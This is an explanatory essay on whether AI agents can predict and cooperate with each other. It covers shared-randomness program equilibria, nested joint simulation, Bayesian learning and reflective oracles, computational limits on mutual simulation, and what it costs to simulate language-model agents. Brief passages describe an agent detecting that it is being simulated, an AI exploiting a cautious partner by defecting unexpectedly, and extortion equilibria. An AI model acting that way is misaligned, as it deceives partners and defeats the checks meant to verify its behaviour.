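Cooper and colleagues describe a game in which a program does need to know why another defected. Players 2 and 3 can each give all three players 3 points, or defect and keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish either of them by transferring 3 of that player's points to the other. If player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player 2 may be cheating, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish, and punishing the wrong one would reward the cheat.

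Their solution is to make all the branches end together. Every program receives the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.004.

1. Each program looks for the first number below ε. Here two numbers come before it, so the program has two earlier steps to examine.
2. It runs all three players' programs, including its own, on the list with the first two numbers removed. That list starts with 0.004, so these runs act immediately, without simulating anyone.
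3. It runs all three programs again on the list with only the first number removed. These runs have one earlier step to examine, and they choose their actions after looking at it.
4. It now has a record of what everyone did at both steps, and it chooses its real action.

Every simulation receives a shorter list than the program that started it, so this tree can't be more than two levels deep. All three programs also use the same list, so they have the same history, including who defected first. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain almost any outcome that repeated play could. Any feasible set of average payoffs can be an equilibrium if each player gets more than the other players could limit them to.

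The programs also have to store their results. With three players and ten earlier steps, a program that repeated every calculation would start about a million runs, though only 30 of the simulations are different. For small ε, this repetition makes the average running time infinite, even though the programs are certain to halt. Storing results keeps the average finite, and it grows only as a power of 1/ε.

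This method requires more agreement in advance than ε-grounded FairBot does. The players have to use the same list and read it in the same way. Filan pointed out that there are many public sources of random numbers and it isn't obvious which one everybody would pick. Oesterheld replied that programs with slightly different values of ε would still halt, but would no longer be playing a proper repeated game. The programs also have to punish anyone who uses private random numbers, because a simulation can't reproduce those. Taken literally, this means that even an agent choosing a password would have to use numbers everyone can see, and rely on the threat of punishment to stop others from logging in.

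### What is out of reach without shared randomness

If there is no shared list, each program can use a private one and pass it on to its simulations. The programs still halt, but each works through a history that the others don't have access to. One program's history may include a defection, which it punishes, while another's contains only cooperation.

This does no harm in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. Payoffs in such games depend on how often each player punishes, but not on whether two players punish at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that in these games private lists are enough to achieve any payoffs the players can reach by acting independently, again provided each player gets more than the others could hold that player to. The Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here is one of these games.

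Private lists fail when punishers have to act together. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces, and each gets 10 if all of them cooperate. A lone defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. The others can defend themselves only if both hire lawyers, who then enforce an equal split that leaves each pirate 9 after fees.

Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4, using a random number so far down the list that the other pirates' simulations never remove it. Each of the other two then sees a defection in at most 3/4 of cases. Their lists are private, so what each sees is independent of what the other sees and of what pirate 1 actually does. Both hire lawyers 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 gets 9. The rest of the time, pirate 1 gets 14 by defecting or 10 by cooperating, which averages 13. Pirate 1's overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from honest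 cooperation. If the other pirates retaliate by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, pirate 1 still gets about 10.66.

Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that use each other's code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates, as long as no program uses an endless loop as a threat. A simulation always has fewer steps to examine than the program that started it. A pirate can therefore cooperate when its own chain of simulations is short and defect when it is long, and only a pirate with an even longer chain will notice. To deter each other, pirates 1 and 2 would each usually need a longer chain than the other, which is impossible.

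Some outcomes become reachable if only one side simulates. Suppose that player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either returns $4 or keeps everything. Player 2 could submit a program that always returns the $4, and player 1 could run that program once and send the money if the run returns the $4. But player 2 would do better with a program that keeps everything a quarter of the time. It would pass the test three times in four and earn $3 on average when it did, for an overall average of $2.25 instead of $2. If player 1 runs the program twice, with independent random numbers, and sends the money only if both runs return the $4, player 2 can't gain by cheating occasionally. The second run is practical because player 2's program doesn't simulate anyone, so running it again doesn't set off further simulations.

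### Watching a joint simulation

In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024), a separate device does the simulating instead of the agents. It runs copies of both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and shows the real agents what happened. The real agents then choose, and only their choices determine the payoffs.

A single simulation does not produce cooperation. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, an agent that is watching one knows that it is not itself simulated. Nobody will respond to its choice, so it defects.

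The device therefore gives the simulated agents a simulation to watch as well, and so on at each level. To keep this from going on forever, it denies each request for a further simulation with some probability, say 1%. An agent that sees the results of 40 nested simulations, for example, knows how many were below it, but not how many agents above it are watching.

Suppose both agents cooperate if everyone cooperated in every simulation they are shown, and otherwise defect. An agent that has seen only cooperation has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, it gains one extra point by defecting. If it isn't, the agents above it will see the defection and defect, and the real payoff will fall from 2 to 0. Defecting therefore lowers the expected payoff by 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1 = 1.97 points. Cooperation remains stable as long as the chance of refusal is at most 2/3, the same limit as for ε. Evidential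 and causal decision theorists can both accept this argument, because the other agent may see the choice and respond to it.

Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an indefinitely repeated game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real decision to the last. Only the outcome of the last round counts, but no agent knows whether it is in that round. Each agent therefore has the same reason not to cheat as a player who expects to meet its partner again.

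For cooperation to hold, an agent must be unsure whether it is real or simulated, however many nested simulations it sees. Suppose that the device never runs more than three nested simulations. An agent that sees three knows that it is real, and defects. An agent that sees two knows that anyone watching it will defect, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies to agents that see one simulation or none. Cooperation fails in the same way in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known last round.

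The equivalence also carries over the bad equilibria of repeated games. One agent could defect whenever the number of simulations it has seen is divisible by ten, require the other to cooperate every time, and defect from then on if the other ever disobeys. With a refusal chance of 1%, the extorter defects in about one real decision in ten. The victim averages about 1.7 points and the extorter about 2.1. The victim complies because rebelling would almost certainly reduce its real payoff to 0. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to help in practice, because players would have to agree to use it and would refuse if they expected it to leave them worse off. But this protects players only against outcomes worse than the default, and the victim here would still agree to take part because it prefers 1.7 to the 0 of mutual defection.

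All of this depends on the agents being unable to tell a simulation from reality. Kovarik and colleagues describe a case where that is easy to arrange. Alice and Bob each authorise a third party, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each submits a program that takes the outcomes of the nested simulations as a list of numbers and returns the amount to donate. Cecile runs the nested simulations on her own computer and donates the amounts that the top-level programs return. The programs receive only the list, so if her computer is secure, they cannot tell whether they are in a simulation. Alice and Bob have to trust Cecile, although Kovarik and colleagues suggest that cryptography might let them run the simulations jointly without her.

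The task becomes much harder if the agents have to make the donations themselves, through their owners' online bank accounts. Cecile would then have to build convincing replicas of the banks' systems, including everything an agent could look up in them. A capable agent might also run its own experiment to find out whether it is in a simulation. Kovarik and colleagues consider this a serious problem and don't solve it. They expect it to grow sharply as an agent has more contact with the outside world.

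## Can agents that learn form correct beliefs about each other?

FairBot and Copycat are given their opponent's code. An agent without that code has to predict its opponent from the opponent's past moves and revise the prediction as play goes on. The regress returns in a new form because the opponent is also learning, and its next move depends on what it has concluded about the first agent.

### A grain of truth

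Game theorists often model an agent that learns about its opponent as a Bayesian. The learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy the opponent might be using. After every round, it raises the probability of strategies that predicted the opponent's move well and lowers the rest. Suppose its prior gives 1% to "always cooperates" and 99% to "tosses a fair coin each round". A coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten cooperative rounds in a row, so after ten such rounds the learner gives "always cooperates" about 91%. If its prior had given "always cooperates" 0%, no amount of evidence would have raised that probability.

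Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, studied infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and plays a best reply to its beliefs. Each player also gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, a condition called the grain of truth. They proved that such players eventually predict each other's play accurately, and that their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. If the opponent randomises, accurate prediction means getting the probabilities right.

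Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the condition with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some round, or forever, but will defect permanently once anyone defects. A player who becomes convinced that the other will first defect in round 10 does best to defect in round 9. Defecting from round 9 is another strategy of the same kind, so the best replies stay within the class that the players consider possible, and both players have a grain of truth.

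Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. Depending on their priors, these two players either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever, and in both cases they learn to predict each other correctly. The theorem also guarantees accurate predictions only eventually, and only in a game that never ends, where repetition already gives the players a reason to cooperate. Two agents that meet once, like the charitable funds with their last $10,000, have no shared record to learn from.

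The example is also fragile. Leike and colleagues point out that it fails if tit for tat is added to the class. A player who has defected might then want to cooperate again, in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will do the same, but no strategy in the class returns to cooperation first.

### Why the best reply falls outside the class

The difficulty is clearer in the game of matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random with equal odds.

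In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) uses this game to show how optimising and predicting can conflict. Suppose each player thinks the other always plays heads, always plays tails or tosses a coin every round, and gives some weight to each possibility. One best strategy for the matcher is to copy the mismatcher's first move in every later round. This wins all those rounds against a constant opponent, and nothing does better against a coin. Likewise, the mismatcher can play the opposite of the matcher's first move in every later round. Neither strategy is among the three the players thought possible.

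If both show heads in the first round, the matcher then plays heads forever, the mismatcher plays tails forever, and the matcher loses every round from the second on. The matcher's beliefs never lead it to change strategy. The mismatcher's one head followed by only tails rules out both constant strategies, so the matcher becomes certain that it is facing a coin, and no other strategy would do better against a coin.

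A larger class doesn't solve the problem. Nachbar considers any class that is "neutral", roughly meaning that it favours no player or action, ignores payoffs and includes trivial variants of its members. Examples are the strategies that remember only the last ten rounds and the strategies that a finite program can carry out. In matching pennies, every deterministic strategy in such a class loses every round to some other strategy in the class. A player able to learn to predict that other strategy would stop losing to it, so the original strategy cannot be a best reply. Randomising doesn't help, because a random strategy is a best reply only if every deterministic strategy it might end up following is one too.

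Nachbar proves that in many games no beliefs allow both players to predict every strategy in a neutral class and also find a best reply within that class. Adding more complicated strategies to the class does not solve the problem, because the best reply then becomes more complicated still. The class of all strategies contains every best reply, but no player can learn to predict every strategy in it, because for any forecasting method some strategy does the opposite of the forecast.

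The theorem shows that learning can fail, but not how often it will. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy in the class. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in many of the same games, including coordination games, where players want to match each other.

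Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, drop all restrictions on the players' priors and how they learn. They change matching pennies so that neither player knows exactly how much the other values winning. For example, the mismatcher might win a coke when the matcher shows heads and a bag of chips when the matcher shows tails. The values of these prizes are drawn at random from a continuous range, once, before play starts.

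If players care only about the current round, a rational player randomises only when its two actions look exactly equally good. For example, if the mismatcher thinks the other player will choose heads with probability 12.7%, and it values losing at zero, it will randomise only if it values the coke at exactly 0.873/0.127 (about 6.9) times as much as the chips. In any given round there are finitely many possible histories, so the player could have reached only finitely many forecasts. The chance that its tastes exactly match one of those forecasts is zero. Both players therefore choose heads or tails with certainty. They can't both have forecast this accurately, because whichever player was about to lose would have switched.

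Foster and Young extend the argument to players who care about the future. They find that, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the others, and play never settles near an equilibrium. In the published abstract, they describe forecasts that are substantially wrong a positive fraction of the time.

Their main theorem covers games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires randomising, so it doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. It also assumes that players optimise exactly and learn only from observed actions. An agent that could read its opponent's code might find the payoffs there.

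### An oracle for programs that use the same oracle

These results leave open whether any rich class of strategies contains its own best replies. The answer came from computability theory, where an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer alone. The standard example is a halting oracle, which determines whether a given program will ever halt. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, other machines with the same oracle, so this kind of oracle doesn't help two agents predict each other.

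Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define an oracle for programs that may use the oracle themselves. It works as follows.

1. Each question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M may put questions to the same oracle while it runs.
2. If the probability is above p, the oracle always answers yes. If it is below p, the oracle always answers no.
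3. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and always answering no would be wrong because it would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and rule 3 allows a random answer in that case. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rules for all programs at once.

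An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It rescales its payoffs to run from 0 to 1, then describes a program that outputs 1 with probability (d − c + 1)/2, where d and c are its payoffs from defecting and cooperating, given the opponent's action. If the oracle reports that this probability exceeds one half, the agent defects. The description refers to the opponent's program, which may refer back to the agent's, but neither agent has to run the other, which avoids the simulation loop.

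In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gains one point on a scale four points wide, so the probability is 0.625 and both agents defect. In matching pennies, if the matcher were more likely to play heads, the mismatcher would always play tails, and the matcher would then always play tails as well. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads or tails with equal probability. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In a game with several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play. The agents agree on an equilibrium because they share an oracle, much as Cooper and colleagues' programs share a list of random numbers.

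### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build a class in which every agent can have a grain of truth.

1. List every probabilistic program that can consult the oracle. Each one is a hypothesis about everything the agent will observe, including what other agents do. Where a program might fail to halt, the oracle fills in the missing probability.
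2. Give every program a positive prior probability. One option is to halve the probability for each extra bit in the program's shortest description.
3. Predict by averaging over the whole list, weighted by current beliefs. A program with the oracle can produce this average, so the average is itself on the list.
4. Ask the oracle which action has the higher expected value, and take it. A program with the oracle can do this too, so worlds that contain other agents of this kind are also on the list.

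Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a class with a randomising strategy also contains a deterministic strategy that the random one might end up following. As Leike and colleagues note, the oracle typically can't be used to compute a deterministic best reply, because when two actions are equally good, the oracle's random answer determines the choice.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 paper concentrated on games whose rules the agents don't know, and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The group, which includes two of the 2016 paper's three authors, supplies that proof for agents that know the game they are repeating.

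When agents don't know the game, a grain of truth in their priors doesn't guarantee that they will correct their false beliefs. Leike and colleagues describe a game of matching pennies in which the matcher repeats heads, heads, tails and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the time and could win every time by playing only heads. But each player starts out nearly certain that any departure from its routine will bring zero reward forever, so neither experiments or learns that it is wrong.

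Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Leike and colleagues prove that if every agent does this, the probability that each is playing close to a best reply approaches 1 over time. This is consistent with Foster and Young's result, because their players optimise exactly and have payoffs drawn from a continuous range.

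Even these agents typically don't learn what would happen if they made moves they have stopped making. Two agents that have settled into defection can therefore predict each other's moves perfectly and still be wrong about how the other would respond to an offer of cooperation.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents discussed so far treat their own choices as separate from the world they are predicting. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that do not make this separation, which they call embedded Bayesian agents. Such an agent has a prior over "universes", each of which describes the agent's own behaviour and everything else. It predicts both its next action and its next observation, and learns from both.

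An agent's own choice can be evidence about another agent's choice. Suppose the agent comes to believe there is a 90% chance that its opponent will make the same choice it does, whether it cooperates or defects. It expects 1.7 points from cooperating (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1) and 0.3 from defecting (0.1 × 3), so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues deliberately base their agents on evidential decision theory.

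Designers don't have to build in the belief that agents are similar. Meulemans and colleagues use a prior that favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents. They prove that under such a prior an agent's own policy always carries some information about its environment. That information may be slight, and the proof doesn't show that it is enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

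If embedded agents have a grain of truth, they converge, up to a small error, to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best reply to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. Those beliefs may be mistaken about actions the agent never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates never sees how others act when it defects. In an embedded equilibrium, by contrast, each policy is a best reply given how similar the agents really are. Meulemans and colleagues' proof of convergence to an embedded equilibrium requires additional conditions.

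They also have to show that such agents can have a grain of truth. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideally intelligent agent, does not have one. Its hypotheses are roughly the environments that a program can generate. No program can carry out AIXI's policy, so these hypotheses don't include a world with a second AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues extend the reflective-oracle construction to embedded agents. They also define an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They prove that one exists.

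### What a computer can approximate

These constructions show that it is logically possible for idealised agents to hold correct beliefs about one another, even when all of them are equally powerful and all are learning. Given the predictor, they might not need long to learn. Meulemans and colleagues cite a standard bound under which the total prediction loss over an endless game is at most proportional to log(1/w), where w is the prior probability of the truth. If w halves with each extra bit needed to describe the truth, the bound grows in proportion to the length of the description.

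Obtaining the predictor is much harder. Leike and colleagues show that no program can compute a reflective oracle, but that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses for each answer that converges on the right one. In general, nobody can tell how close the latest guess is. Wyeth and colleagues distinguish limit-computability from the stronger property of being computable to any precision requested in advance. Their strategies for converging to equilibrium are also limit-computable.

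A search can approximate the oracle. At stage k, it gives tentative answers to the first k questions, as probabilities in steps of 1/2^k. It then runs the programs that those questions are about for k steps, backtracking if it finds a contradiction and moving on to the next stage if it doesn't. Each answer eventually settles down. But at stage 10 there are already about 10^30 possible sets of answers, and a set that passes may still fail at a later stage. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", but suggest that practical methods could be derived from it.

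A finite version of the problem is easier to solve. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a fixed list of n questions about programs, where each program calls the oracle at most B times and only with questions on the list. They turn the list into an ordinary game with n(2B + 1) players, whose Nash equilibria give consistent answers. Ten questions with up to five calls each give a game with 110 players, which any method for finding Nash equilibria can solve. But if the game has several equilibria, two agents that solve it separately may find different ones, and their predictions of each other may then be wrong.

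## Can an AI simulate an equally powerful AI in time to act on the result?

Real AI systems have no reflective oracle. If an AI has another system's weights, running a copy may be the surest way to learn what the other will do. This takes computing power and time, and if both AIs try it, counting the steps shows that they cannot both succeed.

### The budget inequality

Let a be the total number of computing steps that A carries out before it acts, and b the total for B. Suppose A runs an exact copy of B from start to finish, and each step of the copy costs A at least one step. A also needs some steps of its own, w, to do anything with the result. Then

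a ≥ b + w, so a > b.

Suppose A runs for a steps and B runs for b steps. If A simulates every step of B before acting, then a > b. If B also simulates every step of A before acting, then b > a, and these cannot both be true. Faster hardware doesn't help, because the argument holds however many steps either system can run. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) points out that a machine with a limit on its running time cannot simulate itself within that limit, which is the case where A and B are the same machine.

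A deadline makes the problem worse. Suppose A and B run at the same speed, both start at noon and both must act by 12:05. If B thinks until the last second, A's simulation of B will too, so A will have to act before it has the result.

The inequality only rules out two agents each reproducing in full the computation that the other actually carries out. One of them can still simulate the other. Two equally powerful agents don't have to use equal amounts of computation, so if both can run 10^15 steps and B decides in 10^12, A can simulate B hundreds of times and have plenty of steps left over. An agent that wants others to be able to check it could therefore keep its decision process short.

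Agents can also predict each other without full simulation. DupocBot relies on a proof about its opponent instead of running it, and two ε-grounded FairBots cut their simulations short at random. An agent might also need to know only whether the other will cooperate, which may take less computation to find out than repeating every step the other takes.

### Predicting an agent that wants to be unpredictable

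Philosophers came across this problem in the 1960s, while arguing about whether human behaviour is predictable in principle. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined a predictor and a chooser who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The chooser knows what information the predictor has and can work out what follows from it before choosing. If the information implies that the chooser will turn left, the chooser does the same calculation and turns right. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none.

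Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help, because the chooser can work it out. Reversing the prediction at the last moment doesn't help either, because the chooser can copy the reversal. Scriven added that it would be simple to program a computer with the same motive. An AI that wants to exploit a cautious partner has much the same motive, because it gains most by defecting when the partner expects it to cooperate.

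In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), the philosopher David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson found a gap in the argument. They argued that the predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor had enough computing power to finish. Otherwise it shows only that this predictor was too weak. The chooser also needs enough computing power to repeat the predictor's calculation. But the amount each needs depends on how much the other does, and Scriven took for granted that some pair of amounts would let both finish.

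Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to believe it. If each side has to reproduce the other's whole calculation, the premise is false because of the budget inequality. When only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction, and the predictor is right. When the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess. So for any chooser there could be a predictor powerful enough to predict it, and for any predictor a chooser powerful enough to escape it. In a footnote, Lewis and Richardson compare this to countries whose need for weapons depends on how many the others have.

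They also considered a chooser who can calculate for as long as it likes. If the chooser can do that, so can the predictor, and then each waits for the other to finish. Neither ever finishes unless the Compatibility Premise is true.

Agents that want to cooperate don't need this contest, because each can try to make its own choice easy to predict. The budget inequality still applies, since it doesn't depend on what the agents want, but they have less reason to attempt a full simulation.

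### Two predictors that cannot both be right

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves a limit on mutual prediction that holds however much computing power the predictors have. The paper considers devices that a user sets up with a question and that then answer yes or no. Device A "infers" device B if one setting of A guarantees a correct answer to "Will B answer yes?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will B answer no?" Two devices cannot infer each other if every setting of one can occur together with every setting of the other.

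To see why, set A to answer "Will B answer yes?" and B to answer "Will A answer no?"

- If A answers yes and is right, B answers yes. But then B is wrong, because A did not answer no.
- If A answers no and is right, B answers no. But then B is wrong again, because A did answer no.

At least one device must therefore be wrong, even if the devices can do things no computer can, and even if they answer after the event they are asked about.

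The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every combination of questions, but cooperation doesn't require one that broad. If A asks whether B will cooperate and B asks whether A will, both can answer yes, cooperate and be right, as two FairBots do.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, later proved that a computer can simulate its entire universe, including itself, if the universe's laws are computable and the universe can contain a suitable general-purpose computer. The simulation then contains a computer running the same simulation, and so on forever. But the computer always finishes simulating a given moment after that moment has passed. If it finished in time, its memory at that moment would have to contain a complete description of the universe, including the memory itself and everything outside it, so the description would have to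 be longer than itself.

Wolpert also proves that if one universe simulates a second and the second simulates a third, the first simulates the third. Two universes that simulate each other would therefore each be simulating themselves, with the same delay. An agent using such a simulation to make a decision would get an accurate result, but too late to act on it.

### Why no method predicts every program quickly

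An agent could avoid simulation if it had a general method for predicting a program's decision faster than running the program. Suppose someone claims to have a method that takes at most one minute to forecast whether a program will cooperate, for any program that decides within two minutes.

A program called Contrary could apply the method to its own code, get a forecast of whether it will cooperate or defect, and then do the opposite. Contrary takes just over a minute to run, so the method is supposed to work on it. But the forecast is always wrong, so no such method can exist.

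The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, makes a general version of this argument precise. It shows that computers can solve some problems with more time but not with less. In the version in the University of Washington's *Lecture 5*, n is the length of the input, and if r(n) × log r(n) grows more slowly than t(n), then some problems can be solved in about t(n) steps but not in about r(n). For example, some problems can be solved in about n³ steps but not in about n².

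Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the proof as a program of a few lines. It takes a second program as input, runs that second program on the second program's own code for a fixed number of steps, and returns the opposite answer. No other program can give all the same answers within that limit, because when given its own code it would have to return the opposite of its own answer. The theorem includes a logarithm because a universal machine, which can run any program it is given, needs on the order of T log T steps to reproduce T steps of another machine.

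This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Many other claims about how long problems take to solve relied on the exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026, according to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, *Computational Complexity* (2026).

The time hierarchy theorem concerns methods that must work on every program. Contrary is hard to predict because it was built to defeat a forecast, but many other programs are easy. A program that counts to a trillion and then cooperates takes a long time to run, but anyone can tell what it will do by reading its last line. We can't tell from the theorem whether a particular language model can be predicted with such a shortcut.

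### What it costs to run a language-model agent

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active parameter. The active parameters are the weights that the model uses for that token. Suppose B has 100 billion active parameters and deliberates for 20,000 tokens before it decides. Running a copy of it takes about

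2 × 10^11 × 20,000 = 4 × 10^15 operations.

If agent A predicts agent B by running a copy of it, and B generates 20,000 tokens before deciding, the simulation takes 200 seconds at 100 tokens a second. Extra machines won't shorten it in proportion, because each token depends on the ones before it. If both agents have five minutes to decide, A has 100 seconds left to use the result. If B deliberates for the full five minutes, A has no time left after the simulation.

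The estimate covers only B's deliberation. If B first read a 100,000-token contract, A's copy must read it too, which takes another 2 × 10^16 operations. Reading is much faster per token than writing because the model can process many tokens of an existing text at once. The rule of thumb also omits the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

Now suppose B spends another 20,000 tokens running a copy of A, which is the same size. B's decision then costs 8 × 10^15 operations, and A needs more than that to simulate it. But B's copy of A deliberated for 20,000 tokens without simulating anyone, so it differs from the real A, which simulates B. B could instead run a copy of A that includes this simulation, but then A's copy of B would be out of date, and the same problem would recur each time either side updated its copy of the other.

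Most language models also choose their words partly at random, so a single run shows only one of the things B might do. If B cooperates 90% of the time, one simulated run matches B's real choice only 82% of the time. Ten cooperative runs in a row wouldn't show that B is reliable, because B would produce them about 35% of the time. A could run a hundred copies in parallel without taking much longer, but the deliberation alone would require 4 × 10^17 operations.

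### What a copy needs besides the weights

Even with B's exact weights and enough computing power, A can't reproduce B's decision without a good deal more information.

The copy needs everything B has read during the task, including its owner's instructions. One line in those instructions, such as "never spend more than half the budget outside our town", could reverse B's decision. The copy also needs any notes B keeps from earlier tasks.

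Many agents use tools while they think. If B looks up a price or searches a database, A's copy of B has to get the same answer. This is harder if the answer depends on A. For example, if B would send A a question and wait for the reply, the copy will ask the same question, and A has to answer it as it would have answered the real B.

To reproduce a particular run of B, A also needs the random numbers B will use to choose its tokens, and B may not have drawn them yet.

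Finally, the two computers have to make the same rounding errors. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds this to 1,000. Adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Language models add up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests the computer is processing at the same time. The differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, even if it always picks the most likely token. The rest of the text may then differ too.

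### Using a small model as a stand-in

Instead of running B, A could run a smaller model that needs less compute and usually behaves like B. Developers already use small models to predict what large ones will write, a technique called speculative decoding. A small "draft" model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one, and the draft model continues from there. The large model often accepts more than half of the tokens from a well-matched draft model.

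A draft model with a high acceptance rate may still be unable to predict a long deliberation by itself. Suppose it gets each token right 80% of the time, independently of the others. On average it will get four tokens right before its first mistake, and it will get 20 in a row right only about 1% of the time. Even at 99%, it would reproduce a passage of 1,000 tokens only about four times in 100,000. Speculative decoding works because the large model corrects each mistake before the draft model can build on it, and A would lose that correction if it ran the draft model alone.

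If A uses speculative decoding with the full model, it gets an answer from the same distribution as ordinary decoding, but sooner, because checking several tokens together is faster than writing them one at a time. This doesn't reduce the number of operations, since the full model still has to process every token it keeps and some that it discards. The method could let A finish simulating B before B itself finishes, unless B uses it too.

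Token agreement is also an imperfect measure of how well a stand-in predicts B's decision. A stand-in could word everything differently and still reach the same conclusion, so token agreement can understate how well it predicts the decision. It can also overstate this, which is more dangerous. Two 1,000-token replies can agree on 999 tokens and differ only in whether the last word is "cooperate" or "defect". Many tokens are easy to guess, such as the end of a half-written word or a name that has just appeared, but the token that settles the decision may depend on a calculation that only the larger model can do.

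To judge a stand-in, A would have to compare the stand-in's final decisions with B's in similar situations. If B cooperates in 95% of them, a stand-in that always predicts cooperation will be right 95% of the time but will miss every defection.

### When the agent with more computing power does worse

Even if A has enough computing power to simulate B, while B can only reason about A in general terms, A may not have an advantage. The computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a case where it doesn't, called "agent simulates predictor", on a decision theory mailing list in 2010. The LessWrong user cousin_it then presented it in a post, *Example decision theory problem*.

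The problem is a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the box and a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the box if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise. In this version, the agent has enough computing power to run the predictor.

1. The agent runs the predictor and learns whether the million is in the box.
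2. Whatever it learns, taking both gives it $1,000 more, so it takes both.
3. The predictor can't run the agent, but it can work out that an agent of this kind will take both. It leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that can't run the predictor might reason that its choice and the prediction will probably match, so it would take only the closed box and get $1 million. A causal decision theorist would take both boxes whether or not it could simulate the predictor, so the extra computing power hurts only agents that would otherwise have left the $1,000 behind.

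The same thing can happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose B cooperates if it expects A to cooperate, and A simulates B before choosing. A will then defect no matter what it learns. B can foresee this without simulating anything, so it defects and both get 0. If A had not been able to simulate B, it might have cooperated and got 2.

A does not have to use what it learns from simulating B. Before running the simulation, it could settle on a rule such as "cooperate whatever the simulation shows". Abram Demski explores this kind of approach in a post listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page. In his version, the agent chooses its policy early, after only a little thought, so that a weaker predictor can follow its reasoning. But B must still be able to tell that A will keep to the policy.

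Simulation can also hurt the stronger agent when the other agent isn't trying to predict it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example with the following payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B plays left | B plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **A plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, B plays left, because left gives it one more point whatever A does. A therefore plays down and gets 2, while B gets 1. Now suppose B knows that A will simulate it and make the best reply. B will get 1 if it plays left, because A will play down, but 2 if it plays right, because A will play up. So B plays right, and A gets only 1. A would get 2 again if it could convince B that it will play down whatever the simulation shows.

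## How much must one agent know about another for cooperation to pay?

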